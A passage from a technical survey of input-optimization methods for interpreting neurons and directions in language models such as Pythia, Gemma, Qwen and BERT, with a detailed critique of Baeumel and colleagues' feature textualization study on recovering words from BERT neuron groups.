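Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times, from different random texts, on the neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example". The highest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best. Among reasonably fluent texts, with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Activations above 5 occur almost only on such phrases, so someone who had done only the worst run would have missed what the neuron mainly does. The best runs, however, found strong responses to text that a corpus would rarely contain, such as the misspelling "exmaple",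 or "i.e." and "example" run together.

Cardoso and colleagues saw similar variation in GCG. Even runs that began with the same text typically reached final activations that differed by 20% of the highest activation in a dataset. Starting from fluent text rather than random tokens gave the better result in 62% of cases.

Thompson and colleagues also compared how strongly EPO and a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text could activate random directions in Pythia-12B's residual stream. EPO reached higher activations when any text was allowed. The scan did slightly better when they limited EPO to texts with a cross-entropy below 6, so much of EPO's advantage came from unusual texts.

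*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives some idea of what swap searches miss. It describes a search for 20 extra tokens that would push a model's activations towards a target and make it write German. Free vectors in place of real tokens met the goal for 29 of 30 prompts in Gemma 2 2B and 28 of 30 in Qwen3-1.7B, better than a GCG-style search over real tokens. The paper attributes the difference to the discrete search. But free vectors can also have effects that no text can, so even a perfect search over tokens might not match them.

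### Words that need two swaps

Some improvements require changing two tokens together. Suppose a neuron responds to "marigold" and the model's vocabulary splits this word into "mar" and "igold". With invented numbers, the scores of a text that now contains "old house" might look like this:

| Tokens at the two positions | Activation | Fluency penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| old + house | 1 | 4 | −3 |
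| mar + house | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| old + igold | 1.5 | 7 | −5.5 |
| mar + igold | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Adding the whole word would greatly improve the text's score, but adding half of it makes the text less fluent and barely excites the neuron. Other candidates nearly always score higher than a text with half the word, so the search rarely reaches the other half. Thompson and colleagues name this as a particular weakness of EPO. Dropping the fluency penalty solves only part of the problem, because half a word that doesn't excite the neuron still doesn't raise the score.

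Trying pairs of swaps takes a lot of compute. With 12 positions and 512 candidates for each, there are 6,144 single swaps but about 17 million double swaps, and EPO tests only 32 copies of each text per round. Baeumel and colleagues did not have this problem in BERT, because they took their target words from its vocabulary, where each word is a single token.

### Edits from other language models

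A language model can suggest whole words and phrases, which allows larger changes to the text. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) used this idea in two versions of EPO, which were meant to produce more fluent texts and get past local maxima that no single swap can escape. In their tests, plain EPO never found a planted password of more than one token. In one version, *EPO-Assist*, GPT-4o reads the current population every 50 rounds and writes variations, which EPO then refines. GPT-4o isn't told what the latent responds to, so it has to infer the pattern from EPO's texts.

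*EPO-Inpainting* uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to restore masked tokens anywhere in a text. Every 15 rounds, the method freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random quarter of the others. LLaDA then fills in the rest, which makes the text around the frozen tokens more natural.

Graham and colleagues compared the methods on 102 sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. The table gives the share of latents for which each version reached a higher or lower activation than plain EPO.

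| Version | Activation maximized | Beats EPO | Loses to EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Assist | Highest at any token | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | Highest at any token | 60.0% | 37.0% |
| EPO-Assist | Mean over the text | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| EPO-Inpainting | Mean over the text | 53.5% | 46.5% |

The advantage is modest when the goal is a high activation at a single token. The 95% confidence interval is 50.5% to 69.6% for EPO-Inpainting's 60%, and 47.4% to 66.3% for EPO-Assist's 57%. The advantage almost disappears when the goal is a high mean activation over the whole text. All three versions of EPO usually beat the strongest examples from a training corpus for the single-token goal.

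ADAPT, introduced by Cardoso and colleagues in February 2026, relies more on a good starting text. It first builds many texts by adding likely next tokens and keeping the texts with the highest activations. It then improves ten of them in three separate groups, so that one early success does not displace the others. Candidate swaps come from the gradient in half of the rounds, and from the model's predictions of which tokens are likely at that position in the other half. Pressure towards fluent text increases gradually, which seems sensible because adding a constant fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations it reached, and larger penalties lowered them further.

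On 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than EPO for 78.6% of the latents and a higher activation than GCG for 70.4%. GCG beat EPO for 63.2%, whereas Graham and colleagues had found EPO ahead of GCG for 92.4%. These two results are compatible because Cardoso and colleagues counted any text, however garbled, while most of GCG's texts in Graham and colleagues' comparison fell outside the permitted range of fluency. Cardoso and colleagues also gave GCG six independent attempts per latent, whereas EPO used its six places for texts with different degrees of fluency, which tend to become variations of one another. Which method is better therefore depends partly on whether the researcher needs a readable text.

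### Training a model to write the text

All of these methods start again for every neuron or direction. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to do the search instead. In their method, which they published in November, a copy of the model under study receives a direction $v$ as part of its input and writes a text $x$. The original model reads the text, and the score is the best match between the direction and the residual stream at any token:

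$$s(v,x) = \max_t\, \cos\big(v,\, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the residual stream vector at token $t$. The copy first learned from eight million pairs of directions and texts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for texts with a high score, over about 4.9 million attempts. The score rewards a close match in direction, so an input that produces a large activation along $v$ together with many other things can score poorly.

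To test the method, the researchers recorded residual stream vectors from Qwen3.6-27B on unseen web text and searched for texts that reproduced their directions. On 64 of these vectors, a single text from the trained model reached an average cosine of 0.75, and the best of eight reached 0.81. The best passage from a corpus of 10 million tokens reached 0.56, EPO 0.40 and GCG 0.39. The trained model took 3.4 seconds of processor time per vector to write 64 texts, not counting its training, while an EPO run took 932 seconds.

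The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave EPO and GCG only one random start per vector. These methods also optimized a slightly different score from the final comparison's, which subtracts the model's average activation. But the gap is so large that these details probably explain only part of it.

Even with 64 attempts per latent, this search failed to activate 6.5% of 512 sparse autoencoder latents that the trained model had not seen. In a larger sample of 1,998 latents, with eight attempts per latent, it failed for 11.6%, although every one of these latents was active somewhere in a corpus of 60.8 million tokens. Failures were most common among rare latents and those that depend on position or layout. The method failed for 29% of the latents for lists and tables, but for only 0.1% of those for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect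 that a direction alone sometimes contains too little information about the context in which it becomes active.

The method works with one direction in one layer, so it would need changes to handle the BERT groups, which can contain neurons from all twelve layers. But when the expected answer is a single word, trying all 30,522 tokens takes little compute and is guaranteed to find the best one.

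## Reading the optimized input: nearest words and ordinary behavior

A search that moves freely among BERT's embeddings ends with a vector of 768 numbers, so a researcher has to find a word that fits it to say what the neurons encode. The researcher also has to assume that the input that activates the neurons most shows how they respond to ordinary text. The choice of word and the assumption can both be wrong even when the search has found the true maximum. Methods that search over real text don't need to convert a vector into a word, but they still rely on the assumption.

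### The nearest word

Most researchers read an optimized vector $x$ as the word whose embedding $e_w$ has the highest cosine similarity to it:

$$\cos(x, e_w) = \frac{x\cdot e_w}{\|x\|\,\|e_w\|}$$

Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, but what counts as a high value depends on the embedding space. Baeumel and colleagues give the example of "sofa", which in BERT's input space has a cosine of 0.67 with "couch", 0.33 with "pillows" and 0.15 with "unit". Only 100 of about 30,000 words score above 0.3 with "sofa". Roughly half score between 0.1 and 0.2, so a cosine of 0.15 is normal for two unrelated words.

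The inputs optimized for single neurons had an average cosine of 0.124 with their nearest word, and chance alone can produce a similar value. If BERT's word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of the 30,522 tokens. The real vectors are less evenly spread, which probably makes the chance level a little lower. We therefore probably can't learn anything about a neuron from the word nearest to its optimized input.

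Other spaces have very different scales. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that random words in GPT-2's last layer have an average cosine similarity close to 1. A few coordinates can cause this. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that one coordinate contributes more than 99% of the expected similarity between random tokens in two layers of XLNet, another language model. Comparing vectors in such a layer therefore requires the cosine similarity of random pairs as a baseline.

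Which word is nearest can also depend on the similarity measure. For an optimized vector (1, 0.2) and two words at (1, 0) and (2, 2), the cosines are 0.98 and 0.83, so the first word is nearer. The dot products are 1 and 2.4, which favor the second word because its vector is longer. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) shows that the length of a word's vector in BERT varies with the word's frequency, so ranking words by dot product would partly depend on frequency.

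Some words, called *hubs*, are near neighbors of very many vectors. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) explains how they arise. Of 10,000 distances measured between random points in 300 dimensions, most were around 25 and none was below 20. When all distances are this similar, a point slightly closer to the center than the others becomes the nearest neighbor of many of them, even though it doesn't resemble them.

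Nielsen and colleagues then compared the output embeddings of tokens in five language models. They counted a token as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbors of at least 100 others. Most of the hubs were junk, such as line breaks with long runs of spaces in Pythia. OLMo was much less affected when they used a distance that ranks neighbors in the same order as cosine similarity. They expect similar results for input embeddings, but BERT was not among the five models.

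Hubs could explain why, when Baeumel and colleagues' search missed the target word, the nearest words were often random and consisted mostly of symbols. If an optimized vector is far from all words, its nearest word can easily be a hub, whatever the neurons encode. A researcher could check this by optimizing inputs for many unrelated groups of neurons and counting how often each word is nearest. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) uses counts of this kind, including the share of vectors whose nearest neighbor is the most frequent hub. Several methods correct for hubs, for example by lowering the scores of words that are close to many vectors.

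Even without hubs, the nearest word can be a poor guide to what excites the neurons. For 99.7% of the single neurons Baeumel and colleagues tested, some other word excited the neuron more.

### Vectors that read as any text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that a vector's nearest word may have little to do with the vector's effect on a model. They studied continuous prompts, which are lists of free vectors placed before a model's input. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the model performs a task well, while the model's weights stay fixed. The procedure resembles activation maximization, except that the goal is accuracy on a task.

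The researchers tried to find prompts that worked for one task but read as a text about something else. For a chosen text $t$ with $L$ tokens and embeddings $E(t)$, they minimized

$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\|p - E(t)\|^2}{L}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the prediction loss on the task with prompt $p$. The second term pulls the prompt towards the text, with a strength $\gamma$ of 0.01 in the main experiment. They used GPT-2 Large and 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large corpus. The table compares these prompts with prompts of the same length that could read as anything. Overlap measures how many words the prompt's reading shares with the chosen text.

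| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to a text | Relative loss | Overlap with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer to a question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

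Four of the five tasks reached an overlap of at least 94%, and the average loss of accuracy across all five was about 1.5%. One prompt for grading film reviews read, word for word, as a line of code that keeps a number between two limits. Its accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as the average free prompt's.

Khashabi and colleagues also tied prompts to correct descriptions of the tasks. These prompts lost 1.6% accuracy on average, so a fitting text was no better than an irrelevant one. The loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest on the two-grade film reviews. Short texts were harder to match, and with four tokens, prompts that kept their accuracy had less than 60% overlap with the text.

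Each word is the nearest neighbor of a region of vectors. If the closest other word is at a distance $d$, this region includes every vector less than $d/2$ from the word's embedding. Vectors in this region can make the model do very different things, because a prompt enters before the first layer and a deep network can turn small differences at its input into large differences later on.

This matters for neuron groups, but it doesn't explain the successful recoveries in BERT. Khashabi and colleagues started each search at the chosen text and kept pulling the search back to it. The BERT search started from a random input, and the quantity it maximized didn't include the target's embedding. If each token were equally likely to be nearest by chance, the target would be nearest in about one of every 30,522 searches. Chance can't explain 67 matches in 100, so the neurons must have guided the search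 towards these words.

The nearest word after a failed search is much less informative. If a search for "hilltop" ends nearest to an unrelated word, that word may barely activate the neurons. The optimized inputs for relative groups of 250 activated the neurons 1.9 times as strongly as the target word did, so some vectors near unrelated words could also activate them more than the target does. A researcher could test this by pulling the BERT search towards an unrelated word and measuring how far activation falls. The drop may be larger than in GPT-2, since the BERT search adjusts only one vector and short prompts were the hardest to pull towards a text.

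Khashabi and colleagues conclude more broadly that gradients alone are not enough to reverse engineer a model. They imagine searching for an input that makes a question-answering model reply "Joe Biden", and predict that the result would probably be neither fluent nor a description of Biden. They did not run this search. In BERT, a gradient search that did not favour real words still found the expected word for most groups in its best settings, which suggests that their claim is too general.

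### One neuron, several datasets

Even if the reading is correct and the word strongly excites the neurons, it may be a poor description of what they do on ordinary text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem with real sentences. They fed BERT sentences from several datasets and looked for the concept each neuron seemed to encode.

A neuron could seem to encode a single, simple concept in one dataset and something unrelated in another. None of these concepts captured what the neuron encoded, which was far more complex. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw the same effect for linear combinations of neurons, so combining neurons into a group doesn't by itself remove the problem.

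The illusion is like inferring what "north" means from a country's northernmost towns. In Norway these are mostly fishing ports, in Italy they are German-speaking mountain villages, and in Australia they are tropical. Each list has an obvious theme, but none of the themes is what "north" means. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of possible English. If similar sentences lie close together in that space, those at the far end of a direction will tend to have something in common, but what they share will depend on the dataset.

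An optimized input doesn't depend on a dataset in this way, because the search isn't restricted to existing examples. But the recovery test in BERT does use a dataset to select the neurons. It feeds the model the vocabulary one word at a time, which is a very unusual kind of text. The neurons that respond most to "hilltop" on its own might respond to something else in full sentences. Baeumel and colleagues leave longer inputs to future work.

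### Faked pictures and different paths

Optimized inputs have a problem of their own, which is that a network may process them differently from natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that someone with access to an image network can exploit this. They built a unit that responds to feathers in natural photographs but produces a picture of a donut when someone maximizes it. Let $F$ and $D$ be the activations of existing feather and donut units, neither of which is ever negative. A small added classifier $E$ gives 1 for natural images and 0 for optimized ones. The fake unit $A$ is then

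$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F + kE - k)$$

where $k$ is larger than $D$ or $F$ ever gets. For a natural image, $E=1$, so the first term is zero and the second is $F$. For an optimized image, $E=0$, so the first term is $D$ and the second is zero. The classifier was right for 99.49% of test images, since optimized images look unlike photographs from the first step of the search to the last.

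Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to swap the pictures of all the units in the last layer of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. Instead of using a classifier, they added components that stay at zero for natural images and become active only when the activation goes beyond its natural range.

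These networks were deliberately altered, so they show only that optimized inputs *can* mislead. But the ResNet method depends on a gap between natural and optimized activations, and BERT has a large gap too. On average, an optimized input activated a single BERT neuron more than 30 times as strongly as the best word did. Training on real text does little to directly constrain what a neuron does that far outside its usual range.

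Geirhos and colleagues tested whether unaltered networks have the same problem, using Inception-V1. They optimized an image for an output unit such as "cat" and recorded the activations it produced in every layer. Then they measured how well these activations correlated with those for photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

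In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored close to 0. A picture optimized for "cat" had about as much in common with a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza did. The scores rose only in the last third. Early layers detect edges and textures, so some difference there would be harmless. But the middle layers respond to parts of objects, so a good picture of a cat should resemble a photograph of one there. Natural images that strongly activate a unit pass the check almost by definition, but passing doesn't prove that a method is reliable, because it could fail in other ways.

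The same check would be useful in BERT. After recovering "hilltop", a researcher could feed in the optimized vector and the word itself, then compare the activations of neurons outside the group, layer by layer. Pairs of unrelated words would provide a baseline. If the two sets of activations had little in common, the search would have activated the group through different computations than the word does, even though it recovered the correct word.

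### What a maximum can tell us about other inputs

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can learn from a perfect search. They consider a function $f$ whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. An observer knows the exact locations and values of its maximum and minimum, and tries to predict $f$ at every other input. Always guessing the midpoint of the two values gives an error of at most half their difference.

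Their main theorem is that no prediction method can guarantee anything better, even if the observer knows that $f$ is a neural network, that it consists of linear pieces, or that it never switches between rising and falling. For every such function, there is another of the same kind, with the same maximum and minimum, for which the prediction is off by at least half the range at some input. A second theorem shows that the observer can't even reliably tell whether the value at a given input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

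For example, two functions of one number can both increase throughout, from 0 at input 0 to 1 at input 1, while one equals 0.01 at input 0.5 and the other equals 0.99. Because they have the same maximum and minimum, the observer has to make the same prediction for both, and any prediction at 0.5 is off by at least 0.49 for one of them.

Stronger assumptions about $f$ help only somewhat. If $f$ is convex, meaning that it never lies above the straight line between two of its points, the guaranteed error can still be a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how steep $f$ can be helps only if that limit is low. In general, the maximum and minimum fully determine $f$ only if it is constant or a straight line with a single input. According to the paper, penalizing large inputs could also make linear functions with several inputs predictable, because their weights could then be read from the optimum.

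These worst-case results prove that a misleading function exists, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training is likely to produce one. They also discuss an earlier experiment in which people used optimized images to guess which of two photographs excited a unit more. People did better than chance, but the task was fairly easy because one photograph excited the unit extremely strongly and the other hardly at all.

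The recovery test is also much less demanding than the task the theorems address. It concerns one word, and there is no need to predict how the neurons respond to the other 30,521 tokens, because running BERT on all of them is quick. The theorems are more relevant to claims about whole sentences, because there are too many possible sentences to test them all. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside examples from a dataset.

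### Triggers that no dataset contains

Dataset examples show only what someone happened to write, a limitation that optimized text can make up for. Thompson and colleagues studied the neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example". They compared the 64 passages that activated it most, taken from 500 million tokens of ordinary text, with the results of 60 runs of EPO. The optimized texts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher at a cross-entropy of about 4, which is close to the average of 3.7 for ordinary passages of the same length.

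Besides misspellings, the optimized texts included the Spanish word "ejemplo". One text contained "ie example, if" and reached an activation of 6.7, although as a whole it was about as predictable as ordinary writing. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that several phrases separately add to the neuron's activation. This is a useful hypothesis that would be hard to get from a dataset, because people rarely write two such phrases in a row.

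However, the neuron is specific to these phrases only above an activation of about 5. If most ordinary text stays below that level, the label "example" neuron describes only a small part of its behavior. Thompson and colleagues warn that the highest-activating prompts may not be typical, and note that other researchers also look at examples with lower activations.

Another neuron, in layer 3 of the same model, had no single meaning even at its highest activations. The prompts that activated it most contained words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", but also numbered list items and the word "depending". EPO again reached higher activations than any dataset example, but this did little to explain the neuron.

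For a group of BERT neurons chosen for "hilltop", the activation level to examine is the one "hilltop" itself produces, which is usually well below the maximum. The group could behave like the "example" neuron, where inputs related to "hilltop" activate it most strongly but many unrelated words activate it as much as "hilltop" does.

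## Recovering 100 words from groups of neurons in BERT

Baeumel and colleagues presented their experiments in December 2023 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. They call their method *feature textualization*, after feature visualization in image research. They first tried to describe single BERT neurons in words. This went badly, so they used the recovery test to find out how many neurons BERT needs to encode one word.

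Unlike Poerner and colleagues, Baeumel and colleagues let the search end at any vector. They object that a search restricted to real words can't find the best input if that input lies between words or far from all of them.

### One free token between two markers

The input has three positions. The first and last hold BERT's start-of-text and end-of-text markers, which the search never changes. The middle position holds the free token, a list $x$ of 30,522 numbers that replaces a one-hot vector. Its entries start at random values and can take any value, including negative ones.

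The search repeats three steps 5,000 times while BERT's weights stay fixed:

1. Run BERT on the input and read the activation of the chosen neuron, or the mean activation of the chosen group.
2. Compute how a slight change in each of the 30,522 entries would affect this value.
3. Add 100 times this gradient to $x$.

There is no regularization, meaning that nothing in the procedure pulls the free token towards real words.

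Baeumel and colleagues adjusted $x$ instead of the embedding because BERT adds its position and segment vectors later, and they wanted the search to change only the part that carries the word's meaning. Both kinds of search can reach the same vectors, since weighted sums of 30,522 embeddings can produce practically any list of 768 numbers. But they take different steps. If $M_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $g$ is the gradient for the free token's embedding, one step changes this embedding by

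$$\Delta e = \eta \sum_v (M_v\cdot g)\,M_v$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate of 100. A search on the embedding itself would change it by $\eta g$. The sum produces larger steps along directions in which many word embeddings are large, so the search slightly favors directions that real words use.

A learning rate of 100 is unusually high. Searches with lower values did not converge, and Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to the small effect that one neuron has on the network. The starting point may be a bigger cause, because the free token begins as a random mixture of all 30,522 embeddings, and a small change to one entry hardly alters the mixture.

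Baeumel and colleagues read each layer's neurons at the position of the free token, right after the multiplication by $W_{out}$ in the feed-forward block. They do not state whether a group can mix neurons from different layers. It probably can, because they describe how they rank neurons for selection without mentioning layers, and a group of 450 would take up 59% of a single layer.

Baeumel and colleagues also don't mention repeating a search from a different random start. Later researchers repeated their own searches, on other models and with real tokens, and found that the results varied a lot. Repeating the failed searches on BERT might therefore have recovered some of the missing words.

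### Single neurons

Baeumel and colleagues optimized inputs for 924 single neurons, 77 from each layer. They also ran BERT on its whole vocabulary to find the word that activated each neuron most.

The optimized inputs produced a mean activation of 42.5, about 33 times the 1.28 produced by the words that activated the neurons most. The optimized vectors were 1.29 times as long as the vectors of those words, which is far too little to explain the difference in activation. BERT's standard code normalizes the input before the first layer, so the search could not gain much by scaling the vector up.

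The gap was large throughout the network. The activation on optimized inputs fell by an average of 1.87 per layer, from about 53 in the first layer to 32 in the last, while the activation on the best words fell by only 0.03 per layer. By these trends, the optimized input activated a neuron about 36 times as strongly as the best word did in the first layer and 29 times as strongly in the last.

The optimized inputs did not resemble words either. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word, 0.124 overall, rose only to 0.159 in the last layer. These are the closest words for two of the neurons that the paper lists:

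| Neuron | Layer | Closest words, with cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | 1 | swollen (0.12), triassic (0.12), skate (0.12) |
| 225 | 12 | contradictory (0.19), cerambycidae (0.17), conflicting (0.16) |

"Contradictory" and "conflicting" appearing together is only weak evidence that neuron 225 in layer 12 has something to do with contradiction. The two words have similar meanings, so their embeddings are probably close together, and a vector that happens to lie near one will tend to lie near the other. The word between them, the scientific name for longhorn beetles, has no clear connection to contradiction.

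For only three of the 924 neurons, the word closest to the optimized input was also the word that activated the neuron most. Random matching would almost never produce even one such agreement, so the optimized inputs had some relation to the words that most activated the neurons, but they were useless for finding those words.

Baeumel and colleagues also mapped the space with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The optimized inputs and the words were in separate parts of the map. Two outlying clouds contained about 7,000 non-English symbols and unused tokens from the vocabulary.

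Baeumel and colleagues conclude from this that single neurons do not encode words. They treat the gap in activation as especially strong evidence, because it suggests that the neurons are not very sensitive to words. However, the gap is between the activations for words and those for vectors that BERT never receives in normal use. Suppose a neuron had an activation of 1.28 for "hilltop" and 0 for every other word. It would be perfectly selective for "hilltop" among words, but the search might still find a strange vector that raised its activation to 42.5.

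Baeumel and colleagues recognize the related problem that the optimized inputs may be *adversarial*, meaning they exploit quirks of the network instead of revealing what it has learned. Unregularized searches on image networks are known to produce such inputs. If the inputs here are adversarial too, the missing words would reflect the search as much as the neurons.

### Groups chosen for 100 words

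Baeumel and colleagues drew 80 target words at random from the vocabulary, leaving out entries with non-Latin characters, and added 20 by hand so that the set included some frequent words. For each target, they formed groups of four sizes, using either the neurons with the highest activations (the absolute rule) or those closest to their own maximum (the relative rule). They used the same search settings as for single neurons.

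| Selection | Neurons in group | Target is the closest word | Target is among the closest 20 | Mean cosine with target | Activation ratio, optimized input to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 10 | 1% | 3% | 0.015 | 7.9 |
| Absolute | 100 | 22% | 32% | 0.140 | 3.1 |
| Absolute | 250 | 36% | 59% | 0.198 | 2.3 |
| Absolute | 450 | 53% | 66% | 0.263 | 1.9 |
| Relative | 10 | 0% | 2% | 0.008 | 8.3 |
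| Relative | 100 | 48% | 63% | 0.085 | 2.8 |
| Relative | 250 | 67% | 75% | 0.207 | 1.9 |
| Relative | 450 | 65% | 68% | 0.266 | 1.7 |

The relative rule did much better than the absolute rule with groups of 100 and 250 neurons. This fits the concern that absolute selection fills groups with neurons that have high activations for almost every word. But in the largest groups, the two rules placed nearly the same number of targets among the closest 20 words.

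The best group size is less clear. The relative rule recovered 67 words with 250 neurons and 65 with 450. With only 100 words, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 67% runs from about 57% to 75%, so a difference of two words is weak evidence for Baeumel and colleagues' suggestion that 450 neurons may already be too many. The rates also combine the frequent words with the random ones, so they don't show whether frequent words are easier to recover, as one might expect from the theory of superposition.

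Recovery generally improved as the activation ratio fell, perhaps because the search ended closer to the conditions under which the neurons respond to real words. But the ratio can't be the whole explanation, because relative groups of 100 recovered more words than absolute groups of 250 despite having a higher ratio.

Cosine similarity was an even poorer guide to recovery. With 100 neurons, the relative rule gave a lower mean cosine with the target than the absolute rule (0.085 against 0.140), but it recovered more than twice as many words. The target is recovered only when the input is closer to it than to every other word, and an input can move closer to many words at once.

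The successful searches in this setting must in fact have had very low cosines. The 100 cosines had a mean of 0.085 and a standard deviation of 0.06. If 48 of 100 numbers with this mean and spread belong to successes, those 48 can average at most

$$0.085 + 0.06\sqrt{\frac{52}{48}} \approx 0.15$$

A random vector would have about this cosine with its nearest word. The search found the right word in nearly half of all cases, but at similarities that look like chance, so anyone who didn't know the target could not have told these successes from accidents. The low cosines for single neurons are therefore weak evidence that those neurons don't encode words. The mismatch between the closest word and the word that most activates the neuron is better evidence.

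### Successes and misses

Baeumel and colleagues give three examples of successful searches with groups of 250:

| Target | Cosine with target | Next closest words | Their cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| crowd | 0.38 | crowds, audience, audiences | 0.23, 0.23, 0.19 |
| hilltop | 0.28 | rooftop, horizon, buckingham | 0.20, 0.18, 0.18 |
| corresponding | 0.38 | correspond, corresponds, attached | 0.27, 0.23, 0.21 |

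In each case, the target is clearly ahead of the second-ranked word, whereas the leading words for the single neurons above were almost tied. The gap between the top two words could help a researcher judge a result when the target is unknown.

The paper describes these examples as hand-picked, and they do look better than average. If they come from the relative groups, which the paper calls its top setting, the same calculation as before shows that the 67 successes had an average cosine of at most about 0.27. Even a cosine of 0.38 is far from a match, because only 14% (0.38²) of the optimized vector's squared length lies along the direction of "crowd".

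Related words such as "crowds" and "audience" add little evidence that the search found a concept and not just a word, because words close to "crowd" should appear in the list even if the search found only that word. Suppose that "crowd" and "crowds" have a cosine of 0.67, like "couch" and "sofa", and that the rest of the optimized vector is unrelated to either. We would then expect the optimized vector to have a cosine of $0.38 \times 0.67 \approx 0.25$ with "crowds", close to the 0.23 that Baeumel and colleagues found.

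In the best setting, 33 targets were not the closest word to the search's result, but eight of them were among the closest 20 in a vocabulary of 30,522. Some of these near misses may have been trivial, for example if the search returned "crowds" for "crowd". The paper does not list them, and its stricter count treats such a result the same as a random symbol.

The remaining 25 targets were not among the closest 20. Failed searches often turned up symbols, which may mean little because symbols and unused tokens make up almost a quarter of the vocabulary. Without a count, it is hard to say whether symbols appeared more often than expected by chance.

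Near misses were much more common in some other settings. With absolute groups of 250, 23 of the 64 missed targets were among the 20 closest words, compared with 3 of 35 for relative groups of 450. Comparing the settings only by the closest word therefore makes absolute selection look worse than it was.

### Choosing neurons by the word they should return

Baeumel and colleagues admit that their choice of neurons may seem circular, but defend it as a way to test whether the method can produce word-like inputs and how many neurons it needs to do so.

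The search never uses the target's embedding, but the choice of neurons could carry enough information to make success almost automatic, as it would in a very simple network.

Imagine a network with 9,216 neurons, each with 768 random weights. A neuron's activation is the weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and the network has learned nothing. If we choose the $k$ neurons that respond most to some word, the weights of each one will lean slightly towards the word's embedding by luck. The input that maximizes their mean points along the sum of their weights. In this sum, the slight leanings add up, while the random remainders largely cancel out. The cosine between the optimized input and the target is then about

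$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + 767/k}}$$

where $m$ is the chosen neurons' average activation on the target, measured in standard deviations across all neurons.

For 250 neurons, $m$ is about 2.31 and the cosine is 0.80. For ten neurons, $m$ is about 3.34 and the cosine is 0.36. The closest of 30,521 unrelated words would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so this network would return the target almost every time, even from ten neurons.

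Recovery was far less successful in BERT. Baeumel and colleagues chose their groups of ten neurons in the same circular way, but recovered one word out of 100 with the absolute rule and none with the relative rule, so circular selection clearly does not guarantee success in BERT. BERT's layers are not linear, and the search usually ends at vectors that activate the neurons much more than the target does. When the search does end closest to "hilltop", the group must respond most strongly to that direction even at activations well above those the word itself produces.

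However, circular selection can also recover words from the random network, which has learned nothing, so recovering a word from BERT does not prove that training made these neurons represent it. Repeating the test on a copy of BERT with random weights would show how much of the 67% depends on training, but Baeumel and colleagues report no such control.

### What Baeumel and colleagues conclude

Baeumel and colleagues take the successes as evidence that their method works. They write that if a group "truly encodes a word", feature textualization detects it, so they conjecture that the groups in the other 33% of cases did not encode their words. They say that in these cases the method failed completely and the target was "not at all similar" to the optimized input. This description doesn't fit the eight targets among the closest 20 very well, so the conjecture applies most naturally to the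 other 25.

Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. Even if each of the 30,522 vocabulary entries had a cluster of only 250 neurons, the average neuron would belong to 828 clusters. They hope the method can help locate exactly where a model stores a piece of knowledge, but a neuron that belongs to hundreds of clusters is hardly the location of any one word. The range is also uncertain because they tested no sizes between 10 and 100 or above 450.

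The paper claims more firmly that words are "certainly not encoded within 10 or less neurons", because all the searches with groups of ten went so badly. But there are about $10^{33}$ ways to choose ten neurons out of 9,216, and the paper tried only two groups for each word. The results therefore show only that these two ways of choosing ten neurons don't work, and other groups of ten might do better. Even the groups tested contained some information. The target was among the closest 20 words for three absolute groups and two relative ones, while random guessing would put it there about once in 1,500 searches.

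For future work, Baeumel and colleagues recommend adding a regularizer that pulls the search towards the part of the space where words lie. They say their first experiments suggested that this makes optimized inputs more similar to words, but give no numbers. To show an improvement, the regularizer would also need to recover more of the correct words, because a pull towards words in general would increase similarity whatever the neurons encode.

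### Work since 2023

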